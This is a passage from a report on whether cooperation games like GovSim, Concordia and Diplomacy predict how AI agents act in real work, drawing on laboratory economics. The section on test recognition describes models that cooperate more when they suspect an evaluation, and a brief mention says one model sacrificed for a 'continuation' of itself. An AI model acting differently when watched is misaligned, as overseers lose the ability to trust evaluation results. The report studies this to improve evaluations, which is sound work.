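Explaining what the agents did still takes far fewer runs in a small game, because there are fewer factors to test. If three factors might matter and each is either present or absent, there are 2³ = 8 combinations, so 30 trials of each take 240 runs. Ten factors make 1,024 combinations and take 30,720 runs. Researchers can test the ten separately, but they may then miss effects that depend on a combination of factors, such as a threat that works only when an ally is weak.

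Effects that appear many turns later are also harder to explain. Replaying one phase of Diplomacy can show why a player accepted an offer that turn. To find out whether the offer caused a betrayal ten turns later, researchers have to continue the game many times both with and without the offer, which uses up most of the computation that replaying a single phase would save.

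## Whether behaviour in a game predicts behaviour outside it

Even if researchers knew exactly why a model kept its agreements in Diplomacy, they wouldn't know whether it would do the same when negotiating contracts for a company. To find out, they would have to measure the same agents in both settings. Economists have done this with people many times, and their results give some idea of what to expect from AI agents.

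### What a closed game leaves out

The games described so far are closed. Their designers decide in advance which moves are legal, what each outcome is worth and when play ends. Even in Diplomacy, players cannot dispute whether an army has entered Burgundy. Parties to a real dilemma often argue about such matters. Two countries that share a fishing ground may disagree about whether a quota covers fish that boats catch by accident, or about how much next year's stock is worth compared with jobs this year. Either country can also bring in something from outside, such as a trade deal or a court case.

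A sceptic can argue that real-life cooperation largely consists of handling such disputes in good faith, so a closed game measures something else. Mukobi and colleagues were more mildly doubtful about how well lessons from Welfare Diplomacy would transfer. Rating a game's features against the real situation it represents, as Goodman and colleagues did, would show what the game leaves out but not how much the omissions matter.

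The sceptic is right that closed games omit important behaviour, but the games might still predict it. An agent that makes sacrifices to help others when the rules are fixed might also do so when the rules are in dispute. Only evidence from both settings can show whether it does.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* adds reasons to doubt games as tests of language models in particular. It says that results from simple games are hard to generalise, and that complex games make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. It also argues that current models are not very strategic. A model that cooperates because it hasn't noticed how to gain by defecting gives "false reassurance", since a more capable successor may notice.

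### Two alternatives

The Cooperative AI Foundation prefers to break cooperation down into properties of agents and test them one at a time. These properties include whether an agent keeps commitments even when it loses by doing so, how much it values later rewards, whether it punishes those who break norms, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would measure how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately test which agents have it. They could use many tasks for each property, including some that a model would struggle to recognise as tests.

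Predictions made this way depend on two links. Suppose a test of promise-keeping correlates at 0.6 with how well agents keep promises at work, and keeping promises at work correlates at 0.6 with the success of their joint projects. If nothing else connects the test to success, the two correlate at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the test accounts for about 13% of the variation in success. The Foundation would still run whole games, but would use them to check whether agents with known properties produce the expected outcome.

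Some AI safety researchers want much larger experiments instead, with populations of agents in conditions similar to those they would face when deployed across a society. They argue that some harmful patterns may appear only when many agents interact, even if each agent behaves well alone. Such experiments could test whether more credible commitments make everyone better off, or which rules best prevent a few agents from accumulating power. Armed forces have long used wargames for similar reasons.

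These experiments would be expensive, so researchers could try only a tiny share of the possible starting conditions. Some realistic features, such as internet access, could also make the experiments dangerous. A simulated society would also be simpler and shorter-lived than a real one. Supporters of the idea accept that they may never be able to test some of their assumptions about how the results transfer.

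### Following people out of the laboratory

Economists have argued about the same problem since 2007, when Levitt and List published *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* In their model, people's choices depend not only on money but also on who is watching, the context of the decision, and how researchers selected the participants and tasks. One consequence, according to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, is that if money matters more to people as the stakes rise, experiments with small stakes will make them look more generous than they are when a lot is at stake.

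Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, directly tested whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour outside them. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students of the University of London, for three sessions on different days of the same week.

On the first day, participants reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving to charity. On the second, they played seven one-round games for real money. These were versions of four standard games:

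- **Dictator game:** one player divides £10 with another, who has no say.
- **Ultimatum game:** one player proposes a division of £10, and both get nothing if the other rejects it.
- **Trust game:** one player sends some of £10 to another. The amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return.
- **Public goods game:** as in CoopEval, but with four players, who can each contribute up to £10, and a fund that doubles.

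On the third day, participants did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins. As each person left, a research assistant outside made one of five requests for help or money.

| Request | People | Share who agreed or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two light boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a short call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
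| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The researchers calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them, including some that pooled the three requests for money. Only one was statistically significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce two or three. Decisions in the games correlated slightly more strongly with the reports of past good deeds, but none of those correlations was above 0.2.

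Participants were much more consistent from one game to another. Most of the correlations between game decisions were significant, and six were above 0.4. So the games measured something stable about how people play games, but it seemed to have little to do with whether they helped a stranger a day or more later.

### How strong is the negative result?

The experiment could easily have missed a modest link. With 50 people, a correlation must be about 0.39 or higher for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true correlation were 0.2, the study would detect it less than a third of the time. Some game decisions came from only half the participants, which made a link harder to find. And 88% of people agreed to carry the boxes, which left little variation in behaviour to predict.

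The result for money is stronger because the three requests for money had 180 participants between them, which gives roughly a three in four chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. None of the four game decisions that every participant made was significantly correlated with the pooled donations.

But the requests were also unlike most of the dilemmas in this field, because they were small, happened once and involved a stranger who could not return the favour. The experiment is good evidence that one-round games are poor predictors of how much people give to a collector with a bucket, but weaker evidence about whether games predict how neighbours who share a river for years will behave.

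Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also reviewed 26 earlier studies that compared the same people's behaviour in games and in the field. Seven found significant correlations, five found none and 14 had mixed results. The seven include Fehr and Leibbrandt's 2011 study of fishers and a 2010 study of forest users by Rustagi and colleagues. Fishers and forest users share a resource that overuse can ruin, so a game about private and common interest resembles their daily lives more than it resembles a request to use someone's phone.

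This count probably overstates how well games predict behaviour, because researchers are more likely to submit positive results and journals are more likely to publish them. Most of the studies also compared one game with one behaviour, so a chance correlation could be mistaken for a real one. *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, the journal version of the London study, adds a systematic review and a meta-analysis, and still concludes that the games are poor predictors of behaviour outside them.

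### Who benefits

A study of drivers by Burks, Nosenzo and colleagues suggests one reason why prediction sometimes works. In the laboratory, they measured how willing drivers were to cooperate at a cost to themselves. They then observed two choices in the field, one that benefited fellow drivers and one that benefited the experimenters. According to the CeDEx research centre at Nottingham, the laboratory measure predicted the first choice but not the second, which the researchers link to who benefited.

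They offer this as a conjecture, and two choices can differ in many other ways. If they are right, a game would have to match both the payoffs and the relationship between the players, including what each thinks it owes the other. Perrault and Wilder found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made sacrifices for a "continuation" of itself but almost never for a "fork".

Other worries about laboratory experiments have turned out to matter less, at least for people. Snowberg and Yariv compared students with other groups, including online workers, and found that correlations between behaviours were largely similar across the groups. They also found no evidence, in further laboratory experiments, that being observed changed what participants did.

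### Direction and size

Defenders of laboratory games often reply that critics expect too much of the games. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) argue in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that most experiments aim to find the direction of an effect, and that few experimenters expect its size to carry over. For example, if messages raise cooperation by 20 percentage points in a game, they may raise it by only 5 points in a real negotiation, but they should still raise it.

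They explain the difference with a formula. Let an outcome Y depend on every cause that affects it:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

An experiment changes one cause of behaviour, for example by allowing messages, and holds the other causes fixed. The size of the effect carries over to behaviour outside the game only if it doesn't depend on the other causes and each additional unit of the changed cause has the same effect as the last. The direction of the effect carries over under a weaker condition, which is that more of the changed cause always pushes behaviour the same way, whatever the other causes are.

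Kessler and Vesterlund point out that Levitt and List largely accept this. The economist Colin Camerer went further than either side in his reply to Levitt and List. Kessler and Vesterlund report that he distinguished a policy view, which needs results that apply to a particular setting, from a scientific view, which seeks general principles and doesn't need them to apply to any particular setting. They disagree with him about the scientific view, because a principle that held only in the laboratory would not be general.

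Camerer also argued that there was no evidence against the external validity of experiments designed to mirror a particular setting, which would favour purpose-built games. But a lack of such evidence is reassuring only if enough people have looked for it. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, which includes a response to Camerer, Al-Ubaydli and List argue that nobody can draw strong conclusions until researchers do more field experiments that connect the laboratory with the settings of interest.

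Even the direction of an effect may not carry over from one game to another. Caring more about later rewards favours cooperation in a repeated matrix game but had the opposite effect in Leibo and colleagues' grid worlds. Even if the direction does carry over, a company deciding whether to let an agent negotiate on its behalf also needs to know roughly how often the agent will break its word.

List (2026), a prominent critic of laboratory experiments, argues in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments* that it is wrong to treat the enthusiasm for field experiments as a rejection of laboratory ones.

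### The same worries about language models

Most of the concerns about people in laboratories have a counterpart for AI agents.

| Concern about people | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| Experimenters are watching them | The model may recognise a test |
| They bring their own context to the game | The wording may resemble texts from training |
| The stakes are small | Nobody gains or loses anything from the points |
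| Volunteers may differ from other people | The deployed model may have different instructions and tools |
| They have few options and little time | The model can't renegotiate or ask its user |

The Cooperative AI Foundation considers wording a serious problem, citing Lorè and Heydari (2023) to argue that changes in framing can strongly affect how a model plays even when they have nothing to do with the game's structure. The table below uses made-up figures to show how this can make a prediction wrong. It gives how often each of two models cooperates when the same payoff matrix is described in two different ways.

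| Model | "Joint research" | "Price competition" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model A has the higher average, but B would be more cooperative in a job that involves setting prices. The average also depends on which descriptions the researcher chose. A researcher who tries twenty descriptions can at least see how much the results vary. If they vary more between descriptions than between models, a ranking of the models means little.

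Sensitivity to wording is sometimes appropriate. People should also behave differently in "joint research" than in "price competition", and firms that cooperate on prices may be breaking the law. A model that ignored the description entirely might be easier to predict but perform worse.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise a familiar game, suspect that it is being tested, or do both. CoopEval's Gemini agent recognised a prisoner's dilemma from two neutral labels, but it may not have suspected a test. A model that does recognise a test may act as it thinks its evaluators want, which is a different problem from recognising the game.

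The Cooperative AI Foundation cites five papers from 2024 and 2025, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, as suggesting that models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. The Foundation thinks the risk is especially great in simulations that look nothing like the work models currently do. A language model told to rule Austria-Hungary, for example, could easily infer that it is being tested.

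Suppose a model cooperates 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in nine out of ten games, researchers will observe 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% cooperation. If it suspects a test in only one out of ten real tasks, it will cooperate in 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.5% of them. Running more games would not reveal the gap, because the model would suspect a test just as often in those games.

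The bias could also go the other way. A model might betray an ally in Diplomacy because betrayal is part of the game, then deal honestly with a real supplier. Researchers therefore can't correct for test recognition by lowering every cooperation score.

### GovSim: one problem, three stories

Sceptics who find payoff matrices too bare often prefer simulations in ordinary language. An early example is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues built to study how language models share a natural resource (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024).

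In its fishing story, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, and the agents talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, and the fish stock collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Each run lasts at most 12 months.

If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills every time. Each agent then catches 120 tons over the year. Catching just 2 tons more each destroys the lake in three months:

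| Month | Fish at the start | Catch | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 tons instead of 120.

Eight of the 12 models in the main results never made a resource last the whole year. Agents based on Claude 3 Haiku and three other models took everything in the first month. GPT-4o did best, and its groups made the resource last the year in 53.3% of runs. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

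As well as the fishing story, Piatti and colleagues wrote one about shepherds whose sheep graze a shared pasture and one about factories that pollute a river. The resource grows and shrinks by the same mathematics in all three, yet the models seemed to do better with the fishing story. The researchers suggest this is because it requires agents to think about only one quantity, whereas the others involve two, such as sheep and grass.

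With only five runs for each model in each story, the difference might not be reliable. If it is real, changing the story made the problem easier or harder to understand without changing the incentives. A group that saves the lake and ruins the pasture may not care any less about sheep farmers. The simulation also can't show which story better predicts how the model would manage a real shared resource.

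Changing the players also mattered. In one test, four GPT-4o agents established a norm for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. An equality score, where 100 means equal shares, fell from 94.4 in the ordinary runs to 31.26. In one example, the others talked the newcomer into catching less, but results from groups of identical agents were still a poor guide to how equally a mixed group would share.

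Piatti and colleagues found that models' scores on a smaller test of forming beliefs about other agents had a correlation of 0.83 with how long their groups survived in a larger simulation. Stronger models are probably better at both, though, so this doesn't show that belief-forming in particular helps groups survive. A cooperation test has to predict outcomes better than a measure of general ability already does.

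### Concordia: scenarios the agents had not seen

Concordia is a system for running stories in which language-model agents describe what they try to do and a game master decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report a contest that used it to test whether cooperation carries over to new situations. The contest had five settings:

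- merchants haggle over prices
- friends choose a pub, though each has a favourite and some pubs close unexpectedly
- workers decide whether to strike or keep earning wages
- leaders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show talk, then play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt

Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and set the model's prompts. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 unseen scenarios with different times, places, partners and numbers of players.

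An agent sometimes played mostly with copies of itself and a few strangers, and sometimes was in the minority and had to fit in with strangers. In most scenarios it could do well only by finding ways for everyone to gain. A few scenarios included uncooperative partners, so an agent that always cooperated would do badly in them.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers labelled the scenarios by skill before the contest, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results.

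Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the new ones, even though both came from the same five settings. If scores drop that much when the same kind of story is set in another time and place with other partners, they may drop further in real work.

Smith and colleagues suggest that teams may have tailored their agents too closely to the public scenarios. That would make the drop partly a result of the contest, since researchers who study an ordinary model haven't spent weeks tuning it to their game. The small model also sometimes failed to produce relevant output, so a stronger model might have transferred better.

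### Fidelity or vocabulary

A story makes a game more faithful to a real social dilemma only if it changes what the players can do, know or gain. Replacing fish with sheep in GovSim adds a step of reasoning but no new way to cooperate. The reality show in Concordia adds conversation to the games, but the dilemma is still a payoff matrix.

In some of Concordia's other settings, village leaders have to satisfy their own villagers as well as the other side, a demand missing from both Civilization and this field's payoff matrices. Players can also attempt things that nobody listed in advance, so they can at least dispute what an agreement means.

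The openness has limits. The game master, a language model, decides whether an attempt succeeds, and it may be wrong about what villagers would accept in ways that real villagers would quickly expose. The organisers also decided beforehand which strategies counted as cooperative. They had a good reason, since this let them score agents without weighing one player's welfare against another's, but parties to a real conflict also argue about what counts as cooperation.

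Researchers can test how much a game's story affects behaviour by describing the same options, information and payoffs in neutral terms. If agents behave the same way, the story made no difference. If they behave differently, the story affects them, but researchers still need evidence from outside the game to know which version better predicts behaviour there.

### Testing transfer directly

Concordia's unseen scenarios test whether behaviour carries over from one simulation to another. A stronger test would compare agents' behaviour in games with their behaviour in real work. Suppose several teams in a company each have an AI agent, and the agents share a limited pool of computing time. Heavy use slows everyone down. An agent cooperates by postponing jobs that can wait, and defects by running them at busy times.

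This is useful work that agents might do anyway. If they have no sign that they are part of a study, the test resembles what List calls a natural field experiment, in which subjects go about their daily activities unaware of any study. The possible damage is also small, since at worst the work slows down for an afternoon. Researchers could run the test in five steps.

1. **Confirm that the task is a dilemma.** They run scripted agents that always or never postpone jobs and measure the payoffs, as Leibo and colleagues did for Gathering. If the pool rarely fills up, agents have no reason to hold back and the games have nothing to predict.
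2. **Score the agents in several games.** These should include a public goods matrix, a purpose-built game such as the Junior High Game, and a large one such as Welfare Diplomacy. Each needs several descriptions, to show how much the wording matters.
3. **Publish the predictions.** Before anyone sees data from the workplace, the researchers state which agents should postpone most. They also predict the effect of one change, such as showing every team's past use.
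4. **Measure the same agents at work.** The models, goals and tools stay as close as possible to those in the games. The researchers assign agents to teams at random, and someone who doesn't know the game scores judges which jobs could have waited.
5. **Compare the games with simpler predictors.** These include a test of general ability, a direct question about whether the agent would postpone a job, and the assumption that all agents behave alike. A game that does no better than these has added nothing.

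The researchers should also run the task with every agent told to maximise the whole company's output, to separate selfishness from bad scheduling.

AI agents have an advantage over people as subjects in such a study. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez could put each participant in only one field situation, and they used separate days to keep one task from influencing the next. Researchers can start a fresh copy of a model for every game and every task, so nothing the model does in one affects what it does in another.

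The small number of different agents makes it hard to detect a correlation between game scores and behaviour at work. A thousand runs of one model give a precise score for that model but only one data point for the correlation. The table shows how strong the correlation has to be for an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Different agents | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
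| 194 | 0.20 |

A study of ten models would therefore miss all but the strongest links. Researchers could create more agents by varying the code around one model, as the Concordia teams did, but the result would mainly be about differences in that code. The prediction about showing past use is easier to test because the test requires many runs with and without the records, rather than many models. It also checks the direction of an effect, which Kessler and Vesterlund think is most likely to carry over outside the game.

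Even a perfect game could not predict behaviour that varies at random, so the researchers should measure each agent twice in each setting to see how consistent its behaviour is. If the two sets of game scores have a correlation of 0.7 and the two sets of workplace scores have one of 0.5, the correlation between game and workplace would normally be no higher than √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.59. A result of 0.5 would then be close to the maximum, although it might look mediocre.

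If the matrix predicted as well as Welfare Diplomacy, the larger game's extra detail would have added nothing for this purpose. If Welfare Diplomacy predicted better, even after the researchers allowed for general ability, it might be worth using despite its size. If no game predicted anything but the agents behaved consistently at work, the sceptics would be right about this task. Other tasks could produce different results, particularly ones where the agents negotiate or know whom they are helping, so researchers would need to repeat the test on several kinds of work.
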